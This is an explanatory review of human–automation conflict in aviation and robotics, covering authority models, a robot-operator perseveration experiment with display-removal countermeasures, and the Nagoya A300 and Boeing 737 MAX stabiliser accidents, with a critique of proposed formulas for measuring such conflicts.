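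Other researchers have used ordinary Petri nets to model conflicts between drivers and their cars. *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances* represents goals, the conditions that activate them and the links between the two, and searches for situations in which a driver and an assistance system can pursue opposite goals. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* represents what each party is able to do, available to do and instructed to do, and applies this to a driver with automatic speed control. Unlike the awareness token, these nets can in principle express a disagreement between two fully informed parties, like the one at Tahiti, because they contain goals.

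Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, abandons tokens altogether and measures a conflict as a distance. If the automation commands the actions u_A1, u_A2 and so on, and the person commands u_H1, u_H2 and so on, the distance between their actions is

d = √(Σ(u_Ai − u_Hi)²).

Wen defines similar distances for what the two observe and how they interpret it, and proposes e^d − 1 as the severity of a conflict. Unlike a dead transition, a distance can show whether a conflict is growing. But the severity depends on the units. In the unwanted climb, the pilot commanded a vertical speed of zero and the autopilot commanded 1,000 feet per minute, or about 5.1 metres per second. The severity is about 160 in metres per second but has more than 400 digits in feet per minute, so the formula means little until somebody chooses a scale for the distance. Wen also concedes that differences of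 interpretation are hard to measure, because nobody can observe how a person reaches a conclusion.

A patent application first filed in France in 2008, *Détection de conflits de pilotage entre l'équipage et le pilote automatique*, describes a system that detects conflicts without representing the pilot's mind. The system checks whether quantities such as altitude get closer to their desired values within a set time. If they don't, it calculates where they are heading and can sound an alarm. If the desired values are the ones the pilot has selected, this check could catch both the unwanted climb and the halted descent, whether or not the pilot had noticed them, though perhaps not within six seconds. It would have missed the conflict over the Ressac drone if it had taken the desired position from the drone's plan, because after the rain the drone flew straight towards the waypoint its software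 had selected.

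## Who may take control: the robot that returned to base

The safety pilot took control of the Ressac helicopter from its software with a switch and later handed it back, and nobody disputed who was flying. Disputes over control arise when two agents can each take it from the other. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes a landing approach in which the autopilot is following a radio beam down to the runway. The crew extend the flaps, but the aircraft is too fast for the new setting, so the autopilot stops following the beam. Although the crew still mean to land, it climbs towards the altitude they had set on the panel in case they could not.

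Dehais and colleagues blame such conflicts on badly designed sharing of authority. Authority here means an agent's power to control something to the detriment of another agent. Researchers in Toulouse later made a formal model of authority and staged a conflict over control between people and a ground robot.

### Rights over a resource

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) defines authority over a resource, which can be anything an agent needs to reach a goal. A resource can be a physical object, such as a steering wheel or a charged battery, or a condition, such as a safe distance from obstacles.

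An agent X can have three rights over a resource R in relation to another agent Y. Access lets X use R for its own goal. Pre-emptability lets X take R from Y as soon as X needs it. A control guarantee means that once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

Authority is therefore a relation between two agents. A first officer may be able to take the controls from the autopilot but not from the captain. When one agent in a pair gains authority, the other loses some, because giving X a control guarantee removes Y's pre-emptability.

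Mercier and colleagues model the relation as a Petri net with six places, each representing one combination of levels. A token marks the current combination, and each transition moves one agent up or down a level. In the table, the resource is the flight path.

| Autopilot | Pilot | What happens when both need the flight path | Control guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emptability | Only the pilot can use it | Pilot |
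| Access | Pre-emptability | The pilot can take it, and the autopilot has to wait | Pilot |
| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it until they release it | Both |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take it from the other | Neither |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The autopilot can take it, and the pilot has to wait | Autopilot |
| Pre-emptability | No access | Only the autopilot can use it | Autopilot |

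The control guarantee needs no place of its own, because an agent with access has it exactly when the other agent lacks pre-emptability.

Mercier and colleagues call the state cooperation when both agents have only access, and competition when both have pre-emptability. Suppose the autopilot's rules require a climb and the pilot wants to descend. The pilot takes control of the flight path, but the condition for the climb still holds, so the autopilot takes control back. The pilot still has the same reason to descend, so the exchange can continue indefinitely. A search for dead transitions would miss this problem, because both agents' transitions can keep firing.

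Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat every combination except access for both as a potential conflict. By that standard, the normal cockpit is always in potential conflict, since the pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The exempt combination would be worse, because the pilot would have to wait for the autopilot to release control.

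Mercier and colleagues also designed software that changes authority during a mission. It represents the robot's plan as a graph that links each resource to the others it needs. It recognises a conflict when a resource disappears while an agent is using it, or when two agents try to use a resource they cannot share. The software first looks for a new plan that keeps everyone's authority the same. If there is none, it changes the authority, and as a last resort it gives up a goal.

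In the paper's example, an operator steers the robot too close to an obstacle. The robot has access to the steering and the operator has pre-emptability. The software raises the robot's authority to pre-emptability and then lowers the operator's to access, so that the robot can steer away. Between those two steps both have pre-emptability, so even this orderly transfer puts them in competition. Lowering the operator's authority first would avoid this.

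### Four minutes with a robot

The aerospace institute ISAE used a ground robot to study the kind of conflict seen in cockpits. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) recruited 13 defence staff with experience operating robots. Each supervised the outdoor robot from a closed room, using a screen with a large panoramic video at the top.

The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. When it came near the target, the operator took over with a joystick and had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres of the target to read both messages. An experimenter then triggered a false low-battery signal, and the robot's safety procedure sent it back to base.

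The battery icon on the screen turned orange with the words "Low battery", the mode display changed from "Manual" to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The operators had learned these signs during training, had practised the situation once, and knew that they should let the robot go immediately.

Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot drove towards base, and they steered it back. They had 50 seconds to work out what was happening. Afterwards they said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them but they had noticed none of the three signs. The other four let the robot go.

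Tessier and Dehais classify this as competition, with both agents holding pre-emptability over the robot's navigation. That fits the moment when the battery signal ended manual mode, but it fits the rest of the conflict less well, because the robot moved off only when the operator let go of the joystick, and any movement of the joystick overrode it. The operators therefore had the stronger position during most of the conflict, and nine of them used it to pursue the wrong goal.

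The number of participants varies between publications. Mercier and colleagues report that ten of 14 persisted, while *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) reports eight of 12. Four people gave way in each version, so these are probably reports of one experiment with different exclusions and should not count as separate confirmations.

In the table of individual results in the paper by Mercier and colleagues, seven of the ten operators who persisted looked at one or more of the signs, and two of these looked at both the new mode and the "back to base" display. This also suggests that missing the signs does not fully explain why operators persisted. The four who understood did so after between 6 and 35 seconds, and all of them looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Only the battery icon gave the reason for the robot's behaviour. Seeing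 it may have helped them understand, or they may have checked it because they already suspected the answer.

### Perseveration and attentional tunnelling

In psychology, perseveration means continuing an activity after it has stopped being relevant. Attentional tunnelling means focusing so strongly on one task or display that one misses alarms elsewhere. The two often occur together, and the Toulouse researchers do not always separate them. They cite a French accident report for the claim that tunnelling was responsible for more than 40 percent of deaths in light aircraft crashes, and elsewhere cite what appears to be the same report for the same claim about perseveration.

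Dehais and colleagues recorded the robot operators' eye movements and heart rates. These are the averages after the battery signal.

| Measure | Nine who persisted | Four who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95 percent | 82 percent |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress and narrowed attention. The figures fit this conclusion, but people who let the robot return to base also no longer had to drive it. That alone could have lowered their heart rates and left them free to look around.

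Tunnelling may also have led to the conflict. The nine who persisted had been spending more and more of their time on the video since the start of the mission, long before any conflict, so they may have missed the signs because their attention had already narrowed. Nobody performed the mission without a battery failure, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the conflict added to the tunnelling. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which conflict causes tunnelling, which then makes people miss the information that would end the conflict.

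The four who gave way had looked at more of the screen from the beginning, and their heart rates were already lower while they searched for the target. This suggests that some people resist tunnelling better than others, though four people are too few to establish it.

Tessier and Dehais also combined the measurements into a score for detecting tunnelling automatically. They show the results for two operators, one who never understood the conflict and one who did. Both scores rose to the highest level during manual driving, before the battery signal. The second operator's score fell only after the conflict had ended, and took about ten seconds to fall. A system that relied on this score would have interrupted both operators.

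### Taking the display away

Adding an alarm does little for someone who is missing alarms. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay start from Posner and Dehaene's theory of attention, in which people must disengage from one thing before shifting to another. They reason that an alarm gives people something new to attend to without disengaging them from what they are doing. Their remedy, which they call a cognitive countermeasure, briefly removes the display a person is fixed on and puts an explanation in its place.

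The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to do the robot mission with or without the countermeasure. For those who received it, the video disappeared when the battery signal came. The video's area of the screen stayed blank for one second, then showed a message for three seconds that the battery was failing and the robot was returning to base. The video then returned, with the message over it for another three seconds.

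All 11 people in the countermeasure group noticed the battery failure, and nine gave up control at once, according to Tessier and Dehais. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay count ten who made the right decision. The tenth is probably the person Mercier and colleagues list as giving up control after 26 seconds. The eleventh kept control for the full 50 seconds. These two said they had understood the message but thought the battery would last.

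Four of the 12 people in the control group let the robot go, compared with ten of the 11 in the other group. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments.

During the blank second, before any message appeared, nine of the 11 looked at another part of the screen, five of them at the battery icon. This is the best evidence that removing the video helped by itself. But the countermeasure also put a clear explanation in the middle of the operator's view, and the robot stopped while the countermeasure was running. No third group saw the message over an uninterrupted video, so it is unknown how much each part contributed.

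The countermeasure also came at the same moment as the battery failure, so it prevented most of these people from starting a struggle with the robot. Preventing a struggle may be easier than getting people out of one.

### Pilots who would not turn back

An earlier experiment with pilots tested an intervention that came at a later point. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron first watched ten pilots manage their fuel in a simulator. One was convinced that the wrong waypoint was the refuelling area, although the cockpit map showed the right place throughout. When the fuel level did not rise, the pilot assumed they had missed the waypoint and repeatedly flew back to it until the tanks were empty.

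In December 2002 the researchers asked 19 pilots, from a group with 5 to 3,500 hours of flying experience, to fly from Toulouse-Blagnac to nearby Francazal. The landing was designed to be impossible, with bad weather hiding the runway. The safe decision was to return to Blagnac.

| Group | Returned to Blagnac | Landed by luck | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pilots without countermeasures | 0 | 3 | 4 |
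| 12 pilots with countermeasures | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The pilots circled Francazal looking for the runway, focused on the instrument that showed the route to it. In the countermeasure group, an experimenter watching from another computer removed this instrument for a few seconds, usually after two circuits. Short warnings appeared in its place, followed by an explanation on the central display.

Of the three pilots who did not turn back, two said they knew they were flying badly but carried on to test the simulator. The third, who was becoming more and more stressed, had circled five times before the countermeasure came and did not notice any of it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a countermeasure works less well the longer a person has persevered.

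The wording of the message also affected how pilots responded. They ignored "Don't land" because they took it for a fault in the simulator, but responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac", which told them what to do instead.

These pilots were in conflict with the weather and their own plan, not with automation over control. *GHOST* therefore shows that the countermeasure can work on pilots, and the robot experiment shows that it can work in a conflict over authority, but neither tested it on pilots struggling with an autopilot.

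In 2015, Dehais and colleagues studied pilots again and found that surprised pilots focus narrowly on the information that surprised them, whereas the robot operators had stayed fixed on their old task. If a pilot is staring at the display that shows the autopilot's strange behaviour, removing that display could take away the evidence the pilot needs.

A working system would also have to decide for itself when to intervene. The 2005 proposal by Dehais, Goudou and colleagues uses a Petri net that tracks likely values of the aircraft's speed and altitude alongside the crew's settings. When the autopilot disconnects or changes mode on its own, a timer starts. The system reports a conflict if the crew have not completed the correct procedure when the time runs out, or if the aircraft's settings match none of the states the net predicted.

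For example, an aircraft climbing to 21,000 feet exceeds its speed limit in a jet stream, and the autopilot disconnects. The crew slow down and re-engage it, but by then the aircraft has passed 21,000 feet. The autopilot comes back in vertical speed mode and climbs with no altitude limit. The net had predicted a different mode, so the system would detect the mismatch without eye or heart measurements from the crew.

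### From the robot to the aircraft

The robot experiment does not measure how often pilots come into conflict with their automation, because the researchers designed the mission to produce a conflict at the worst moment. It did so in about two-thirds of cases. The survey by de Boer and Hurts is a better guide to routine flying, where most surprises are harmless.

Pilots should be in an easier position than the robot operators, because they can feel the aircraft move, usually have a colleague beside them, and train for much longer than the operators' 20 minutes. Cockpits also have audible alarms, whereas the robot's were silent because the researchers wanted to study visual attention. However, earlier simulator studies found that pilots can miss audible alarms too.

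The countermeasure is harder to transfer to aircraft, because the robot stood still while the video was missing and an aircraft cannot do that. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay would use it only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and there is a serious danger, such as a collision. They consider it best suited to head-up displays, which project information in front of the windscreen, because the same information is available elsewhere in the cockpit.

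Measuring attention in flight is possible but difficult. In a set of slides, Dehais (2015) reports on six pilots who wore an eye tracker in a light aircraft, and on a test of pupil size with only four participants. Dehais warns of "strong limitations", since 23 factors influence pupil size.

The most important difference from a cockpit is that the robot was always right. Under the instructions, a low battery meant returning to base, so everyone who resisted was making a mistake. An autopilot with a faulty sensor can be wrong, and a message that persuades nearly everyone to give way would then lead them to accept the error.

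### Who should prevail

The model describes who can take control, but not who should. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) believes it should always be the pilot. IFALPA writes in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) that pilots must be able to take full control whenever they want, without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". They should also be able to undo or override any automatic reconfiguration if it is wrong or if they judge this necessary for safety. In the model's terms, the pilot would always have pre-emptability over the flight path, and the automation would never have more than access.

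The best argument for this position is that automation cannot recognise a situation its designers did not foresee. A pilot who knows that a warning is false can ignore it, but only if the aircraft allows this. If it doesn't, the result can be an accident like those at Nagoya and on the Boeing 737 MAX, where automation overpowered the pilots. A second argument is that it would be unfair to hold pilots responsible for a flight path they had no power to change. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, from August 2025, points out that international rules make the pilot-in-command the final authority over the flight, and that European rules give the same person ultimate responsibility for its safety.

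The robot experiment raises a problem for this view. The operators could override the robot at any moment, and most of them did so by mistake. IFALPA also says that pilots must know the status of every such system at all times, with clear indications and good training. But the robot's operators had three indications and had practised the situation the same day. IFALPA has itself drawn attention to such gaps in awareness in a paper on trim, the adjustment that relieves pilots of steady pressure on the controls. According to African Pilot's (2026) account of the paper, there are several documented cases in which crews of fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers pass on the pilot's commands, did not know that the trim was badly wrong until the situation had escalated.

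Supporters of protections that the pilot cannot override draw the opposite conclusion. Airbus airliners, for instance, have systems designed to prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The argument is strongest for limits like this one, because a pilot almost never has a good reason to stall an airliner. A pilot who has to avoid a mountain can pull back fully and rely on the computer to prevent a stall, since it reacts faster and does not panic. Aircraft with such systems already fly under the rules that make the pilot the final authority, so those rules evidently do not require that the pilot be able to override every control.

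Dehais and colleagues accept that automation should ideally override dangerous actions, but they consider this meaningless if the operator does not understand what the automation is doing, since each may then keep overriding the other. Such automation also depends on its sensors, and a pilot who cannot override it has no defence when the sensors are wrong.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) discusses compromise designs that combine protections with a more informative display, so that control can pass smoothly between pilot and autopilot. These designs would help a pilot who is ready to take over, but they don't settle whose commands prevail if the two conflict.

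Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, argues that authority should depend on the situation. If the pilot has no time to respond, or cannot respond at all, the automation should be able to act without permission. For example, if an engine fails late in the take-off run, the choice between stopping and continuing may have to be made within a second or so. If the automation always had to wait for the pilot, the decision could come too late.

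A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the probability that the automation has judged the danger correctly, and q the probability that the pilot would deal with a real danger in time. Let M be the cost of leaving a real danger unanswered, and F the cost of an unnecessary intervention. If the automation always succeeds when it is right, and a pilot left alone never reacts to a false danger, then the automation should act when

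p(1 − q)M > (1 − p)F.

Suppose the two costs are equal. For a pilot who cannot respond, q is 0, and the automation should act if it is more likely right than wrong. If pilots responded as often as the robot operators who did not receive the countermeasure, q would be one-third, and the automation would have to be right more than 60 percent of the time. At the countermeasure group's rate of 10 in 11, the figure rises to about 92 percent, so better explanations weaken the case for letting automation act alone.

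IFALPA's position is most convincing where p is doubtful or an unnecessary intervention could be fatal. Fixed protections make most sense where p is very high, and Inagaki's argument applies where q is close to zero. But p and q can change within seconds, and someone or something has to estimate them. Mercier and colleagues call the criteria for transferring authority "meta-authority" and leave them to future work. Automation that decides when the pilot is no longer capable may be wrong, as it would have been if it had used the tunnelling score to judge the operator who understood the robot. If the decision is left to the pilot, the transfer may not happen when it is most needed.

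The pilots' organisations IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association accept artificial intelligence in aviation only as a support tool. Their joint paper, which African Pilot (2026) reported on in January, leaves command, accountability and final decisions with humans.

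## Pilots against the stabiliser: Nagoya and the 737 MAX

Pilots' organisations want crews to be able to take control without exceptional strength because, on some flights, crews could not. In three accidents, automation turned the horizontal stabiliser one way while the pilots held the elevators the other way. A China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Java in 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in 2019. The crashes killed 610 people. The flight recorders stored the positions of the controls almost second by second, so Wen's proposed formulas for measuring conflicts can be tried out on the data.

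### Two surfaces for one job

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge. The pilot moves the elevators quickly with the control column, but holding them in place takes steady effort. For a lasting change, the pilot or the autopilot slowly turns the whole stabiliser to a new angle until the elevators can return to neutral. This is called trimming, and pilots do it with a thumb switch or with a hand wheel beside the thrust levers.

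On the A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account of the Nagoya accident. Turning the stabiliser by one degree therefore has much more effect than turning the elevators by the same amount. If the stabiliser turns far enough the wrong way, the elevators reach the limit of their travel before they can cancel its effect.

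### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. At 11:14:05 UTC he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when reducing thrust. Triggering it selected go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off.

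The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode, but the aircraft stayed in it. At 11:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. It is not clear from the cockpit recording who did this or why. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thinks the crew may have wanted the autopilots' help to return to the normal descent path, but in go-around mode the autopilots commanded a climb.

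| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser, degrees nose-up | Elevators, degrees nose-down | Pitch, degrees nose-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 11:14:18 | Crew engage the autopilots | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 11:14:31 | First officer keeps pushing | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 11:14:37 | Stabiliser reaches its full nose-up position | 12.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
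| 11:14:49 | First officer disengages the autopilots | 12.3 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes over | 12.3 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| 11:15:11 | Captain gives up the landing | 12.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 |

The A300 had an override that let the first officer push against the autopilots. Enough force on the column mechanically disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot turned the stabiliser further nose-up because it was set to climb. The first officer also pressed the thumb switch three times to trim the nose down, but the switch did nothing while the autopilots were engaged.

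The crew disengaged the autopilots at 11:14:49, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The aircraft was losing speed, and at 11:14:57 automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, probably without realising how far the stabiliser had moved. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground at about 11:15:45, a hundred seconds after the first officer touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

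Leaving go-around mode was also harder than it looked. Pressing the land mode button had no effect until the crew had selected another vertical mode and another lateral mode. If a pilot selected only a vertical mode, "GO AROUND" disappeared from the flight mode annunciator although part of the mode was still active. The operating manual did not mention this.

### Two flights with a false sensor reading

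The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failures, explains that the placement of the new engines tended to pitch the nose up and that MCAS was meant to offset this. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

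On 28 October 2018, Lion Air's mechanics replaced the left sensor on a 737 MAX, and the new sensor read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric trim motor. They landed safely but did not report having to switch off the motor. The following morning, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610.

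The 737's trim scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17, with neutral at 4. MCAS first activated at 23:22:33 UTC, when the crew retracted the flaps, and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again and later retracted them. From 23:25:27, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time, mostly to between 5 and 6 units, while the first officer searched the handbook for the right checklist and read it out.

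At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. From 23:31:00 MCAS trimmed nose-down four times, for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only ten. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, reports that the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right never went above 15.3.

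| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser, units |
|---|---|---|
| 5:39:23 | Crew engage the autopilot | 5.6 |
| 5:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 5:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims back | 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | Crew switch off the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS activates, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
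| 5:43:11 | Motor is on again, and the crew trim nose-up briefly | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The false reading affected the autopilot before it affected MCAS. The left computer used the reading to calculate a minimum speed that was far too high, and the autopilot lowered the nose to reach that speed. The autopilot disconnected when the aircraft began to descend, and MCAS started four seconds later, as the flaps finished retracting.

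Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, so the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The motor came back on just before MCAS activated for the last time. The pilots then pulled with up to 110 pounds of force according to the report's summary, or 180 according to its detailed history, but the nose kept dropping. All 157 people on board died.

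At Nagoya, the autopilot was in a mode that the crew had selected by mistake. The annunciator showed the mode, and the captain twice pointed it out. On the 737 MAX, a false sensor reading set off MCAS without any selection by the crew, so the conflict began as one of knowledge. Disconnecting the autopilots early would have stopped the stabiliser moving at Nagoya, but it would not have stopped MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was off.

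### What the designers expected pilots to do

Airbus meant the override as protection against a faulty autopilot, and expected pilots to disconnect the autopilot if they suspected a fault. The manual warned against overriding an autopilot that was working normally in land or go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found this confusing, because the manual did not explain how to tell when an override was appropriate. The A300 also allowed pilots to help the autopilot by pushing the column while it was capturing the descent path, so a crew could have learned from ordinary flights that pushing was safe.

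Airbus originally included a sound that warned of continuous stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for it to sound less, but Airbus removed it altogether when the autopilot was in command. At Nagoya, this left only two position indicators and the turning trim wheels to show the stabiliser moving, all low down between the pilots in a dark cockpit.

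AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises the Indonesian investigators' findings. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. It had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major". The investigators concluded that the assumptions behind this classification were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly.

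In the recorded data, the Lion Air captain first trimmed against MCAS after about 11 seconds and the Ethiopian captain after 14, though they may have pulled on the column sooner. After a few activations, the Lion Air captain usually responded within three to six seconds. The first officer responded to the last four activations after two to nine seconds, so the amount of trim, rather than response speed alone, distinguishes the five minutes in which the crew kept control from the final minute. An assumption about response time alone does not cover whether a pilot will undo all of the stabiliser's movement, or keep doing so twenty times.

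*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), a study of formal verification, quotes a US regulation under which pilots must be able to make an "initial counteraction" of certain failures without exceptional skill or strength. They may do this by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. Because the requirement is for an initial counteraction, a design could pass a test in which a pilot counters one activation and still exhaust a crew who have to counter many, or who have switched the system off with the stabiliser in a bad position.

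Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, says Boeing had given operators information about MCAS four months before the accident. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the agency's view that the existing procedures, properly followed, would have allowed the crew to recover. The Denpasar crew's safe landing supports this view. So does the Ethiopian aircraft's speed, because flying faster increases the air load that a pilot has to overcome when trimming by hand. The aircraft's engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and from 5:41:21 it flew faster than its maximum operating speed.

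But the crew had received only instructions about MCAS, not formal training, and they had other problems to deal with. A stall warning was shaking the captain's column, the two airspeed displays disagreed, and the autopilot had twice failed to engage. The autothrottle had also stopped receiving valid commands. The only sign of this that the EAIB mentions is that the annunciator still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", the thrust mode for the climb.

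The agencies also dispute why the sensor failed. The NTSB believes a bird probably struck it and broke off its vane. The EAIB points instead to earlier electrical and flight control faults on the aircraft. Either way, the failure of one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

### Repairs before and after the accidents

Airbus had developed most of a fix before Nagoya. In March 1985 an A300 went out of trim while the autopilot was holding an altitude. Airbus then changed the autopilot so that a push or pull of more than 15 kilograms would disconnect it, but the change did not cover go-around mode or the last part of a landing. Two more aircraft went out of trim after a switch to go-around mode, at Helsinki in 1989 and at Moscow in 1991.

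In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that extended the automatic disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It was classed as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", and China Airlines decided to update each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident. The first officer struggled with the autopilots between about 900 and 560 feet above the ground, where the modification would have worked, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considers that it would have prevented the abnormal trim. French authorities made the modification mandatory in August 1994. Even with it, a pilot below 400 feet could still override the autopilot in go-around mode without disconnecting it.

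The fix for the 737 MAX came after the second accident. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with new software that changes MCAS in three ways.

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Uses one sensor at a time | Compares both, and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
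| Can activate again and again | Activates once for each event of high angle of attack |
| Can move the stabiliser further than the elevators can counter | Always leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft |

The FAA also required simulator training. Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS off on both accident flights, where the readings differed by 21 and 59 degrees. The comparison does not show which sensor is right, and it would not detect a fault that affected both equally. The other two changes matter more in that case because they reduce the effect a false activation can have.

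Certification rules also changed. According to *Software is infrastructure*, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, whose safety analyses underestimated the risk. A US law of December 2020 tightened oversight of such delegation and requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. In December 2022, Congress required an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. The deadlines for fitting these to existing aircraft are counted from the certification of the largest model, the 737-10.

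### Measuring the conflicts

Wen cites the 737 MAX crashes as examples of conflict between people and AI, using "AI" for any automation that can sense, decide and act. In Wen's scheme, a conflict typically begins with a difference in observation, which leads to differences in interpretation and then action, but it can also begin at one of the later stages. The conflict at Nagoya fits this second pattern, because no sensor had failed and the captain had read the mode correctly.

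Wen measures an observation conflict as

VOD = x_A − x_H,

where x_A is the value the automation observes and x_H the value the person observes. Each is the true value plus errors. The automation's errors come from sensor faults (f_S) and cyberattacks (f_C), and the person's from mistakes (f_H) and sabotage (f_I). The true value cancels out, which leaves

VOD = f_S + f_C − f_H − f_I.

This works if the person has an independent view of the quantity, but pilots often depend on the same sensors as the automation. When the Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor, the left-hand system had calculated an airspeed of 308 knots. The captain's display showed the same figure, so the captain's VOD was zero even though the figure was wrong. The first officer's display showed 332 knots, for a VOD of −24. The formula doesn't specify which pilot's figure to use.

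Neither accident aircraft displayed the angle of attack, which set off MCAS, so x_H does not exist for this variable. The nearest substitute is the reading from the right-hand sensor, which the pilots could not see either. The distance d is then the absolute difference between the two sensors' readings. Wen's severity, S = e^d − 1, depends on the units here, as it did for the unwanted climb in the simulator.

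| Flight | Distance | Severity in degrees | Severity in radians | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | 21° | 1.3 billion | 0.44 | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | 21° | 1.3 billion | 0.44 | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | 59° | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Crashed |

Even with the units fixed, the severity indicates little about the danger. It is the same for both Lion Air flights, although one landed and the other crashed.

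Wen multiplies severity by probability to get the risk, R = P × S. The probability is supposed to rise with the distance and reach 1 at some maximum, d_max. But below that maximum the formula reads

P = BETA.INV(P, α, β),

where BETA.INV is the inverse of a cumulative beta distribution and α and β set its shape. P appears on both sides and d does not appear at all. If α and β are both 1, the function returns whatever goes into it, so every value of P is a solution. Wen may have meant to put d/d_max inside the function. With α and β at 1, that would give P = d/d_max, so an analyst who set the maximum at 90 degrees would get a probability of 0.66 for the Ethiopian flight, and one who set it at 59 or less would get 1. Nothing in the paper helps to choose between them.

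The measure of interpretation is also flawed, because it can be above zero when the two parties agree. Wen represents each party's interpretation as a list of probabilities and uses cross-entropy as the distance between the lists. If a pilot and a computer both put the chance of a stall at 50 percent, they agree completely, but the cross-entropy is 0.69.

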